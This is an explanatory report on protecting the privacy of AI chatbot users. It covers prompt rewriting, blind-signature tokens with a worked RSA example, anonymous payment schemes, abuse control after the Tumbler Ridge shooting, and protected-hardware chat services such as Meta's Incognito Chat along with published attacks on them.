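*PromptPET* (Yang, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) measured how four kinds of prompt rewriting, all done by a model on the user's own machine, affect privacy and answer quality. The privacy score measures how much the rewriting changes the advertising profile that GPT-4.1 infers from the prompt, and the quality score measures how closely the new answer matches the original one. Both scores run from 0 to 1. An unchanged prompt scores below 1 for quality because the model words its answer differently each time.

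| Rewriting | The nurse's "lithium" becomes | Privacy | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | lithium | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Delete | a blank marker | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Generalise | "a health matter" | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Replace | a different treatment | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Add a decoy | lithium, plus a second question about something else | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The decoy method did best because the chatbot still received the real question, and software on the user's device removed the answer to the false one. But the scores measure protection against advertising profiles, and a decoy does little to hide who is writing. The nurse's manager would still find the lithium and the animal hospital in the text. The rewriting model also needs about 9 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than many laptops have.

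Pham and colleagues tested whether rewriting conversations prevents re-identification. One of the methods they tested came from OpenAnonymity, which Ken Liu and Erik Chi are building. It replaces names, employers and places with placeholders and smooths out distinctive writing habits. A model that compared the original and rewritten conversations gave the rewriting about 4.8 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but the program linked almost as many users as before. A harsher method, which replaced the text word by word, made the conversations unintelligible, yet the program still linked 40% to 50% of the developers.

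Rewriting failed partly because it left the subject of each chat intact. A user also counted as identified in the test if the program linked any one of their conversations, so a defence had to work on all of them.

Even these results may overstate how well the defences work, because the program did not search the web. *AgentDoxx* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations of rewriting also left out attackers with web access. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) argues that the details that expose a writer are often the ones that matter most to the answer. Someone who wants advice on a long family dispute, for example, has to describe the family.

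## Blind tokens: paying for a chat without being identified

Even if a prompt reveals nothing about its author, the payment can identify her, so Duck.ai's subscribers have to trust DuckDuckGo not to connect their subscriptions to their chats. In 1982 the cryptographer David Chaum, who was designing electronic cash, found a way to remove the need for such trust. His blind signature lets a company confirm that somebody has paid without learning who. Chaum compared it to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The carbon copies the signature onto a slip inside that the signer never sees, and the customer later takes out the slip and spends it.

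### A blind signature in small numbers

One common version uses RSA, a signature method that works with remainders. Suppose a chat company publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a number, it raises the number to the seventh power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and taking the remainder again. This recovers the original number because a number raised to the power 21 leaves the same remainder as the number itself when divided by 33.

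Suppose the night nurse wants to buy one question about her shifts and her lithium.

1. Her software picks a random token, 5, and a random blinding factor, 2, and keeps both to itself.
2. It cubes the factor to get 8, multiplies that by the token to get 40, and sends the company the remainder, 7. She is logged in, so the company knows who is asking.
3. The company charges her account for one question and signs 7. The seventh power of 7 is 823,543, which leaves 28.
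4. Her software divides 28 by the factor, 2, and gets 14. This is the company's signature on 5, a number the company has never seen.
5. Later, without logging in, she sends 5 and 14 with her question. The company cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves 5. The numbers match, so it answers the question and adds 5 to a list of spent tokens.

Dividing by 2 works because the company signed 5 × 2³. Signing raises this number to the seventh power, which turns 2³ into 2²¹, and 2²¹ leaves a remainder of 2. The result is the signature on 5 multiplied by 2.

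The company's records show that the nurse sent 7 and received 28, and that somebody later spent 5 with the signature 14. To connect the two, the company would need the blinding factor, which never left her device. It cannot work backwards from 7, because other tokens with other factors would have produced the same number:

| Token | Blinding factor | Remainder of the factor cubed | Token × that remainder | Number the company receives |
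|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 40 | 7 |
| 2 | 26 | 20 | 40 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 7 |
| 8 | 14 | 5 | 40 | 7 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 40 | 7 |
| 20 | 29 | 2 | 40 | 7 |

A valid token in this example is any positive whole number below 33 that shares no factor with 33 other than 1. There are 20 of them, and for each one exactly one blinding factor produces 7. Because the nurse's software chose its factor at random, the company learns nothing from the 7 about which token she holds.

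Suppose two other customers sent the numbers 10 and 26 that day. When the token 5 arrives, the company can find a factor that would connect it to each customer. The factor is 2 for the nurse, 29 for the customer who sent 10, and 31 for the customer who sent 26, so all three customers are equally likely to have spent the token. More computing power would not help, because the missing information is not in the company's records.

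Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret 7. They also hash the token before signing it. Otherwise someone could pick any signature, say 4, cube it to get 64, divide by 33 to get a remainder of 31, and spend 31 as a token without paying.

### Kagi's search tokens

Kagi, a search engine that charges subscribers instead of showing advertisements, introduced blind tokens in February 2025. The tokens use Privacy Pass, a protocol that the IETF (2024), an internet standards body, had recently standardised. Kagi uses elliptic curves instead of RSA, but its customers go through similar steps. Their browser collects tokens while they are logged in, then sends one with each search instead of the cookie that identifies their account.

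At launch, the browser collected 500 tokens at a time, which took a laptop about a second, and each account could have 2,000 a month. The batch size fell to 300 in March 2025, according to the version history on Mozilla's Firefox extensions site. By January 2026, Kagi had raised the monthly limit to 3,000. All tokens from a given month expire together at the start of the month after next, so their expiry dates don't distinguish one customer from another.

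Customers give up their personal settings in this mode. Kagi considered letting the browser send three of them (language, region and safe search), but estimated that among 1,000 users, only about 20 would share the tenth most common combination and only one would use the tenth most common language. Kagi could then recognise every search that person made, so it decided not to send any settings by default.

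At launch, the tokens did not cover Kagi's AI chat service, Kagi Assistant. Only the most expensive plan included the Assistant, and a token does not show which plan its owner has. Kagi could have signed each plan's tokens with a different key, but that would have sorted anonymous customers into smaller groups. Kagi planned to add the Assistant within weeks, but in January 2026 its help page still listed this as "soon to follow".

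Kagi's *Changelog* (2026) records that Privacy Pass began to work on 16 October with Quick Answer, which writes an AI answer from the search results, and with a feature that summarises results on the page. The entries from July to early November do not mention adding support for the Assistant. Subscribers can therefore get a short AI answer with a blind token, but they apparently still have to log in for a conversation.

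### A fresh key for each chat

The Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat*, an application that Ken Liu and Erik Chi are building, uses blind signatures for whole conversations. The user's browser obtains a blind-signed ticket. When she starts a chat, the browser exchanges the ticket for a temporary access key that does not identify her, and uses the key to send her prompts through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. The browser gets a new key for the next chat.

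Liu and Chi's servers only hand out the keys, and the chat history stays in the browser. Unlike DuckDuckGo's servers, they do not receive the text of typed chats.

In the Brave interview, published in May 2026, Liu described the application as the work of two doctoral students, with some early users. A university was paying for the models, and he said they might have to start charging users. Until they do, the tickets hide who is entitled to use the service rather than who paid.

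Customers of LLM-Tor, an open-source project, buy credits under their own identity, turn them into blind tokens, and spend one token with each prompt. They send their prompts over Tor, a volunteer network that hides where a connection comes from. LLM-Tor's server reads each prompt to run a moderation check before forwarding it. It also requires two longer-lasting blind tokens with every request so it can recognise and block an abusive customer without knowing their name.

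One of these tokens lasts as long as the account, so all of a customer's requests are linked to each other, though not to her identity. If she put her full name in one prompt, LLM-Tor could connect it to everything else she had asked.

### Deposits instead of tokens

A blind token has a fixed value, like a coin. This suits searches, but AI companies usually charge developers by the amount of text, so one message can cost a hundred times as much as another. *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, proposes a scheme for paying variable prices anonymously. The scheme holds the money on the public ledger of Ethereum, the cryptocurrency platform Buterin co-founded.

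A user deposits money once. With each request, she sends a zero-knowledge proof that she is one of the depositors and that her deposit covers the request. The proof convinces the company that both statements are true without revealing anything else. The company charges the maximum price for every request, then gives her a signed refund for the difference between that and the actual cost. Her number of requests times the maximum price must not exceed her deposit plus her refunds.

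If she deposits $100 and the maximum price is 20 cents, she can make 500 requests before counting refunds. If each request actually costs 5 cents, she gets $75 back, enough for another 375. The refunds from those pay for more, and she can make nearly 2,000 in all.

The scheme punishes anyone who uses the same credit twice. Each numbered credit corresponds to a straight line on a graph, and the line's height at x = 0 is the user's secret key. Each request reveals one point on the line, and it takes two points to work out the line. If a user spent one credit on two messages and revealed the points (2, 10) and (5, 19), the line would rise by 3 for each step to the right, so its height at x = 0 would be 4. Anyone could calculate this key and take her deposit.

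The proposal would leak some information because refund amounts differ. A commenter who had been an engineer at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, pointed out that the company also sees how long each reply is and how quickly the model writes it. With enough requests, it could use these patterns to group messages by user. The commenter suggested selling replies in a few fixed sizes at fixed prices, which would waste about 20% to 40% of what users paid for.

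Crapis and Buterin's proposal is not yet a service. Developers at Zeko, a blockchain project, built a demonstration but left out the anonymous rate limits and penalties because these would have made the proofs slower. Chainbound's *Private API Credits* describes a simpler scheme that uses only blind signatures and Privacy Pass. Customers of Venice AI, a chat service that competes on privacy, have asked for blind-signed payments. In May 2026 the request was still in Venice AI's backlog.

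### What users can check

Anyone can check the mathematics, and Kagi, LLM-Tor and the Open Anonymity Project all publish the code that runs on the user's device. A programmer can confirm that the software picks the blinding factor at random and does not send the token until it is spent. Kagi subscribers can also use their browser's developer tools to check whether their anonymous searches include a login cookie.

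She should also check search suggestions. Some browsers send Kagi what she types before she presses enter, and Kagi warns that the browser may attach her login cookie, which the extension cannot prevent. Kagi offers a separate address for suggestions that avoids the problem, but people who set up Kagi by hand have to enter it themselves.

Publishing a design also lets outsiders find mistakes in it. Crapis and Buterin revised their scheme so that users would send an encrypted running total of their refunds. The former Hugging Face engineer noticed that the company would recognise each total, because it had signed the same one after the user's previous request. The engineer then wrote a simulation that reconstructed every user's chain of requests, and Crapis changed the scheme to disguise the total each time.

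The guarantees depend on the user's software behaving as published. If the nurse's software always chose 2 as its blinding factor, the company could undo the blinding by dividing each number it received by 8. (Dividing 7 by 8 gives 5 in this arithmetic, because 8 × 5 is 40, which leaves 7.) *Privacy Pass is Anamorphic* (Kutyłowski and Sobolewski, 2026) shows that a dishonest program could also choose numbers that look random but contain a hidden message identifying the user. Even an auditor with all the company's secret keys could not tell this program from an honest one by its output.

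Kutyłowski and Sobolewski are most concerned about phones and security chips whose inner workings the user cannot inspect. Their warning also applies to web applications, because a website can send altered code to a single visitor. Users of Liu and Chi's application can avoid this by running the published code on their own computer, as the Open Anonymity Project explains in its instructions.

Users also need to know that the company signs everyone's tokens with the same key. If it signed the nurse's tokens with a separate key, it could identify them as hers by checking them against that key. LLM-Tor includes its public keys in its published code, so customers can compare them.

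### What still identifies a user

Blind tokens hide which account a request came from, but Kagi still receives the user's IP address. If the nurse collected tokens at 10:58 and somebody at the same IP address spent one at 10:59, Kagi could guess that it was her. Kagi therefore recommends leaving time between collecting and spending tokens, or spending them through Tor or a VPN. In Liu and Chi's application the browser calls OpenRouter directly, so a user who wants to hide her IP address from OpenRouter should also use Tor or a VPN.

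Regular habits can link requests even when the addresses differ. Kagi gives the example of a person who searches for lunch near the same street at 11:58 every day. A company that kept all the searches it received could guess that one person had made the lunch searches, though not who.

Anonymity also depends on the number of other users. A token proves that its owner is one of the people who collected tokens during the period when the token was valid. If 10,000 people did, the company learns almost nothing about who the owner is, but if only four did, it has a one in four chance of naming the owner before looking at the time, address or text. A new service with few users can therefore offer little anonymity even if its mathematics is correct.

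Conversations reveal more than separate searches. Liu and Chi's application uses one key throughout a chat, so the provider can tell that all the messages in the chat came from the same person. Using a new key for each message would not help much, because the application sends the earlier messages again with each new one.

The company that runs the model also reads the text, and some texts identify their author. One participant in the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal saw little point in hiding a user's identity while leaving the prompts readable. Another answered that unlinkable payment still stops a company from building a profile over time. It does prevent profiling through payment records, but Pham and colleagues found that a provider can sometimes link chats by their content. Services that also want to hide the text need another technology, such as protected hardware.

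### Tumbler Ridge and the case for knowing who is asking

AI companies use accounts to limit how much each customer uses, ban people, and detect abuse that is visible only across many chats. If a provider could not single out an abusive customer of an unlinkable service, it might block the whole service, including its honest users.

The strongest case for accounts comes from a mass shooting in Canada. On 10 February 2026, according to the police, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, according to one lawsuit for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports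 that about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, but the company decided her chats did not meet its criteria for an imminent threat.

She then opened a second account. OpenAI had systems to stop banned users from returning, but it found the account only after the police released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Victims and their families are suing. In the most recent complaints, they allege that the public relations team overruled investigators who wanted to contact the police, which OpenAI denies.

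If the service had been unlinkable, OpenAI could still have flagged the conversation, because it would have received the same text. But it would have had no account to close and no name to give the police, and after the shooting it could not have searched for her other chats.

The case supports being able to report users more than being able to ban them. The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT, even though OpenAI linked chats to accounts. The lawsuits focus on OpenAI's decision not to contact the police when it knew which account the chats came from. With an unlinkable service, OpenAI would not have had that choice, so the objection to such services remains even if OpenAI chose badly.

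### Controlling abuse without names

Per-request filters are the easiest replacement for account checks, since the provider can read every prompt anyway. LLM-Tor checks each prompt before forwarding it. *ProxyGPT* (Pham, Sheffey and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which volunteers submit other people's questions to chatbots and earn blind-signed electronic cash, while software on the volunteer's side filters out unwanted requests. A filter can stop a plainly dangerous question, but it cannot recognize a plan that someone has spread over many sessions.

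Rate limits restrict bulk abuse. Kagi's customers cannot exceed 3,000 tokens a month without asking for more, and each token works once. Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials* warns that a reusable credential is riskier, because a thief could copy it many times without detection. Researchers have designed credentials that stop working after a fixed number of uses and still keep the uses unlinkable. These limits hamper a spammer sending thousands of messages, but someone planning violence may need only a few. People can also sell their tokens.

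Revocable credentials come closer to a ban. LLM-Tor can block the long-lasting token that comes with each request, but a banned customer could return with a new account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. Crapis and Buterin propose a financial penalty instead. Users would put down a second deposit, which the company could destroy if they broke its rules. The company could not keep the money, so it would have no financial reason to accuse people falsely, and the public could see how often it destroyed deposits. But the proposal as first posted does not explain how the system would find the right deposit, since requests do not reveal which depositor sent them. Users would also struggle to appeal without revealing who they were.

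Kutyłowski and Sobolewski describe a way to identify abusers when necessary. A company can already hide a mark in some kinds of token to flag risky customers without their knowledge. One yes-or-no mark divides customers into two groups, and ten would divide them into 1,024, so each added mark makes everyone easier to identify. A longer hidden message could contain the customer's identity in encrypted form. The company would split the key among independent organisations, such as charities, and nobody could read the identity unless enough of them agreed.

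In a case like Tumbler Ridge, such a committee could have given the police a name. Users would have to trust its members not to cooperate too readily, and a court might be able to compel them. Users would also have to accept software that embeds their identity, in hidden form, in every token they spend. Kutyłowski and Sobolewski warn that a dishonest program could use the same technique to expose everyone.

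## Meta's Incognito Chat and other services that run in protected hardware

Blind tokens can hide who is paying for a chat, but the company that runs the model can still read it. On 13 May 2026 Meta launched Incognito Chat, which is available in WhatsApp and the separate Meta AI app. Meta says that even it cannot read these chats. It does not save the conversations, and the messages disappear by default, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026). In August Meta was still extending the feature to more users, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026).

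Meta uses ordinary conversations with its assistant to choose which posts and ads people see. If Incognito Chat works as described, Meta doesn't have the text of those chats and can't use them for this. An ordinary temporary chat lacks this protection, because the provider can read it for as long as it is stored.

### Memory that the operator cannot read

Incognito Chat runs on Private Processing, a system that Meta introduced in 2025 so that WhatsApp could summarise people's messages without Meta seeing them. Private Processing relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor meant to stop the machine's operator from seeing the data inside.

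On a normal server, an administrator with full control can read anything in memory. In Meta's system, the programs that handle chats run in a confidential virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software. The AMD processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that a security unit inside the chip creates and never releases, so an administrator who copied the memory would get scrambled data. The Nvidia chips that run the model have a similar protected mode, and the two kinds of chip exchange data over an encrypted channel.

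A company could claim to use protected hardware while sending the chats to an ordinary server, so the user's phone needs to check the machine before it sends anything.

### From the phone to the model

Suppose the night nurse asks her question about lithium in Incognito Chat. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised in October 2026) describes each step.

1. Her phone gets an anonymous credential, which works much like a blind token. It proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying her.
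2. The phone downloads encryption keys from Fastly, an outside company that delivers web content, to stop Meta from giving the nurse a key of her own and recognising her by it.
3. The phone sends an encrypted connection request through a relay, also run by Fastly, using the protocol Oblivious HTTP. Fastly sees the phone's IP address but cannot read the request. Meta's gateway decrypts the request, checks the credential and picks a machine without seeing the address.
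4. The machine replies with a remote attestation, a report signed by its AMD processor. The report contains a fingerprint of the machine's software, which is a short string that changes if anyone alters the program. It also contains a random number that the phone has just chosen, so an old report won't work.
5. The phone checks that the fingerprint appears in a log kept by Cloudflare, another outside company. If the entry is missing, has expired or is on a list of withdrawn software, the phone does not connect.
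6. The phone sends the question, encrypted so that only the protected machine can read it. The model answers, and the machine stores nothing. If the nurse asks a follow-up question, her phone sends the earlier messages again.

Oblivious HTTP alone would hide the nurse's identity from Meta but not her question. It encrypts her request for Meta's gateway, which decrypts it. If the question inside were in plain text, Meta would read about the lithium without knowing who took it, much as OpenAI does when a question arrives through Duck.ai. Meta's design adds a second layer of encryption inside the first, and only the protected machine has the key to it.

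Hiding the sender also depends on Fastly and Meta not combining their records. Fastly knows which address sent a request and when, and Meta knows when each request arrived. If the two companies compared these times, they could probably match requests to addresses when traffic is low.

### What Meta still learns

WhatsApp can see that someone has opened Incognito Chat, but not what they typed or what the model replied, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026). Meta could therefore know that the nurse opened it at four in the morning, after a shift.

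Her IP address may also become visible to Meta. Once Meta's gateway has picked a machine, some features, which Meta doesn't name, send the rest of the conversation directly over Meta's network instead of through Fastly. Meta argues that this is safe for the text because by then it can no longer steer a particular person to a tampered machine.

Web search is a larger gap. If the model needs current information, it writes a search query and sends it in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta allows up to five queries per message, each at most 100 characters long, and does not attach the user's identity. But the query itself can identify someone. "night nurse animal hospital lithium employer change shifts" is only 58 characters long, and the nurse's manager would recognise her from it. It is safer to turn web search off before asking a sensitive question,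 because the app shows users the exact queries only after they have been sent.

### What attestation proves

A valid attestation proves that a genuine AMD processor signed a report about a particular piece of software, but not that the software is harmless. If Meta wrote a program that copied every chat to another server, and recorded the program's fingerprint with Cloudflare, the fingerprints would match and the nurse's phone would connect.

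The log makes it risky for Meta to secretly run a special version of the software for one user or one day, because every version that phones accept has an entry, and researchers can ask to see the program behind it. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that the log is a simple list kept by a third party. It lacks the chained structure that some public logs use to expose changes to old entries, so outsiders have to trust Cloudflare not to alter it.

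Meta also writes the code that checks the attestation, which is part of WhatsApp. Outsiders can examine the app much more easily than a server because it is on their own phones, but few people would notice if an update weakened the checks.

The fingerprint can also miss part of what a machine runs. Before the launch of Private Processing, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for such gaps, and it found several. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four:

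- The machine loaded some settings after the processor had taken the fingerprint. An insider at Meta could have used them to make the machine run extra code, such as a program that logged every message, and the attestation would still have passed.
- The fingerprint left out the tables that tell an operating system what hardware it has. A dishonest operator could have added an invented device with access to the protected memory.
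- The phone believed the processor's own statement about which security updates it had. A processor with an old, broken version could have lied.
- Attestations did not include a fresh random number. Someone who broke into one machine once could have saved its report and keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely.

Meta fixed all four. The random number in step 4 is one of the repairs.

### Two audits of an earlier version

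Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks on the review and reported 28 issues, eight of them high severity (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025). Meta fully resolved 16 before launch and partly resolved four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and explained each decision in the published report.

Two of the medium-severity findings concerned the nurse's anonymity rather than her text. Trail of Bits warned that Meta could identify users by changing the keys for the credentials or for Oblivious HTTP, presumably because a key used for only a few minutes would reach only a few phones.

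The security firm NCC Group separately audited message summaries, the first feature to use the system, and summarised the audit in its *Public Report* (2025). The audit took 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider, almost ten times as many as the audit of DuckDuckGo's VPN. NCC Group listed 21 findings, bringing the total for the two audits to 49, according to heise online's *WhatsApp's AI writing help promises maximum data protection*.

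Both examinations are unusually thorough for a consumer AI feature, and Meta deserves credit for publishing findings that embarrassed it. But Meta paid for both, and both appeared in August 2025, almost nine months before Incognito Chat. Meta releases a new version of the base software about once a week to pick up security updates, so it would have released about 37 new versions between then and the launch. Researchers can see from the Cloudflare log that a new version exists, but somebody still has to examine it.

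### How much of Meta's system outsiders can examine

In April 2025 Meta promised to give researchers the software image that runs on its protected machines, to publish the source code of some components, and to extend its bug bounty, which pays people who report security flaws. By October 2026 the white paper promised the compiled programs (binaries) to "eligible researchers", who can also run them in conditions close to those on the live service.

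Meta does not publish the models or their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each chat. These are not programs and can't open a network connection on their own, but together they determine what the model writes in its web searches. Meta says it has designed both to send as little as possible. Outsiders can't read the instructions, so they can only watch what the queries contain.

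Meta delays giving researchers software versions that contain a security fix a supplier has asked it to keep secret, but normally releases them within 90 days. Until then, phones may accept a program that no outsider has seen.

Compiled code is also hard to read. Publishing the source code helps only if researchers can build it themselves and get the same fingerprint as the running version, a property known as reproducible builds. Otherwise the published code and the running code could differ. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards reproducible builds but that full reproducibility was still difficult. TechRepublic noted in August 2026 that the mechanism for outside verification had faced scrutiny.

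Users can check one part themselves. WhatsApp has a report, off by default, that records what the phone sent to Private Processing, the reply, the attestation and Cloudflare's signature. From this report, an expert could confirm that the nurse's phone had connected to software in the log, and the nurse could look for messages she never meant to send.

### Apple, Google and Confer

Other companies run similar systems, and they differ most in whether an outside researcher can obtain and examine the code that is running.

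Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles tasks that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, such as summarising an email. Apple publishes the binaries of its server software and a tool for running them, so researchers can study the programs. But it has released only part of the source code, and researchers cannot reproduce its builds.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the code on Apple's devices and sent their own requests to the live service. They found that the devices followed the published protocol, but the servers were less strict than the documentation describes. Apple's "one-time" tokens, a form of blind token, worked two to five times. The servers also accepted tokens copied from another Mac, although Apple's documentation describes a check that should have prevented this. A signature check that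 appears in Apple's public source code was not active.

None of these faults revealed anyone's text. One detail of the tokens could allow requests from the same device to be grouped, but only the machine processing a request receives everything needed to do so. The missing signature check is the most instructive result, because someone who had read only Apple's source code would have believed that the servers performed that check.

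Dittmar and colleagues also found that answers did not depend on earlier requests. This fits Apple's promise to store nothing, though a server that secretly kept a copy could give the same answers. The device decides, without telling the user, whether to process a request itself or send it to Apple's servers, and the researchers found no setting to keep everything on the device.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia and Intel chips. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all binaries for this version too, and to let researchers use live machines in a research mode through its bug bounty. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. It keeps a ledger of every machine in the Google fleet. For the most sensitive components it requires attestations based on hardware from at least two independent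 makers, so breaking the security of one chip should not be enough to defeat the check.

Google announced its own system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 for features on its Pixel phones. It runs on Google's own AI chips and AMD processors. At launch, outsiders could read a technical description and a review by NCC Group, which is less than Apple offers. NCC Group concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing people's data unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. The system is therefore useful protection against a rogue employee, but it offers little reassurance to users who are worried about Google itself.

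Confer, a chat service from Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, gives researchers the clearest access to the software they need to check. It publishes the code for its protected machines, designs the builds to be reproducible and records each release in a public log, so a researcher can read the source, build it and compare the fingerprint with the one the server reports. Confer can do this partly because it is small and uses models that anyone can download, which means its users do without the leading companies' closed models.

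### Attacks on the hardware itself

All these designs assume that no one can extract secrets from the processor. In October 2025, three academic groups published attacks that broke this assumption in different ways.

| Attack | Access needed | What it meant for attestation | Makers' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse (ETH Zurich) | control of the server's own software, but no physical access | a dishonest operator could read protected data and fake attestations on AMD processors | AMD released a fix |
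| Battering RAM (KU Leuven and others) | physical access to the memory slots, once, with a device costing about $50 | on AMD processors using an older type of memory, a tampered machine could pass | AMD and Intel regard physical attacks as outside what they promise to prevent |
| TEE.fail (Georgia Tech, Purdue and others) | physical access and control of the operating system, with parts costing under $1,000 | the attackers extracted Intel's attestation keys and could sign false reports; they also undermined Nvidia's attestation | AMD and Intel gave the same answer, and AMD planned no fix |

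Intel and AMD have been consistent, since they never promised to stop someone who can open the server and they leave that risk to the company that owns the building. But a user who hears that "not even Meta" can read a chat would not guess that the promise excludes people inside the building.

Meta's white paper excludes attacks that defeat attestation from its threat model because, according to Meta, they would require collusion with the hardware makers. TEE.fail is a strong counterexample in principle, because the attackers forged Intel's attestations without Intel's help. Meta uses AMD processors, and the attackers did not extract AMD's attestation keys. They did recover secret keys from software running inside an AMD protected machine, and similar keys protect the connection to the nurse's phone.

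Meta's best defence is the list of its system's processors that it published after the Trail of Bits audit. Somebody who bought an AMD server and compromised it could not pass it off as one of Meta's. An attacker would have to reach a listed machine in a guarded data centre. Few people could do that, and most of them work for Meta or its suppliers.

An attacker inside the building would still struggle to target one person. If Meta had 1,000 such machines and the attacker had compromised one, each new session would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it. The attacker could not direct the nurse there because the gateway cannot identify her. Over millions of sessions, though, the compromised machine would expose thousands of chats, and users' phones would not detect the problem.

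Meta also lists weak points in the Nvidia chips. Their memory is not encrypted, and when a model is too large for one chip, the chips exchange data over an unencrypted link. To protect that data, Meta relies on the link's speed and the lack of equipment for sale that could tap it. Meta is considering newer chips that encrypt the link.

### What a sealed chat would cost

The law professor Theodore Christakis has proposed a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive topics. A provider could promise by contract not to train on these chats, show them to staff or use them for advertising. But it can best resist a court order like the one that made OpenAI preserve chats in 2025 if it never has readable text. A sealed mode therefore also needs protected hardware or a model that runs on the user's own device.

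A service that protects only sensitive chats needs a way to identify them. If users have to switch the protection on, they must know in advance that a conversation will turn to, for example, their health. If the provider switches it on automatically, software has to read the message first, either inside the protected machine or on the phone. Protecting every chat would avoid the problem, but the provider would lose most of what it now learns from its users.

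The most serious drawback is that safety monitoring becomes harder. Private Processing can run classifiers on a chat, but Meta designed it so that the company cannot infer the results, even from the amount of data that passes between programs. The system can refuse to answer a dangerous question, but it cannot alert anyone. If OpenAI had used such a system, its staff would not have seen the conversations they debated reporting before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

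Sealing also hides the provider's mistakes. If a chatbot gave the nurse dangerous advice about her lithium and the conversation disappeared, she would have no copy unless she had saved one, and the company would have no record that a regulator could demand. A provider that cannot see bad answers will be slower to correct them.

A service could block abusive devices without identifying their owners, although this would not help the police find out who the owners are. Apple's devices put a longer-lasting token inside each encrypted request, which would let Apple block a device this way. Apple says it does not yet use the token for this.

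Sealed chats also have fewer features. Meta's protected machines keep no data between requests, so any memory of the user could be stored only on her phone, and web search brings back the gap described above. Most people would hardly miss these features when asking about shift work and medication, but they would miss them on a project lasting months.

Incognito Chat is the closest thing to a sealed mode from a large chatbot provider. Confer offers similar protection for all its chats, and Duck.ai offers partial protection of this kind for the two models it runs at Tinfoil.

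### OpenAI's plan for client-side encryption

In November 2025, during the dispute over the 20 million conversations, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company's long-term plans included client-side encryption for ChatGPT, which would make private conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI. He said the work was in active development but gave no date.

Client-side encryption, which Duck.ai already uses to synchronise chats, keeps the key on the user's device. This is easy for stored history but harder for a live chat, because the model needs readable text. OpenAI would have to decrypt the message in protected hardware, as Meta does, or limit the promise to what it stores afterwards. Stuckey did not say which it would do.

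He also wrote that automated systems would look for safety problems and that a small team of reviewers might see the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life. This would let OpenAI see some dangerous conversations, which Meta cannot do in Incognito Chat, but it means that conversations the software selects would leave the encrypted system, and users would have to trust that selection. If OpenAI published the software and let phones check its fingerprint, researchers could see what triggers a report, but people planning violence might also learn how to avoid one.

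OpenAI does not appear to have introduced the encryption for ordinary chats. According to its help pages from October and November 2026, authorised staff and contractors can still read these chats.
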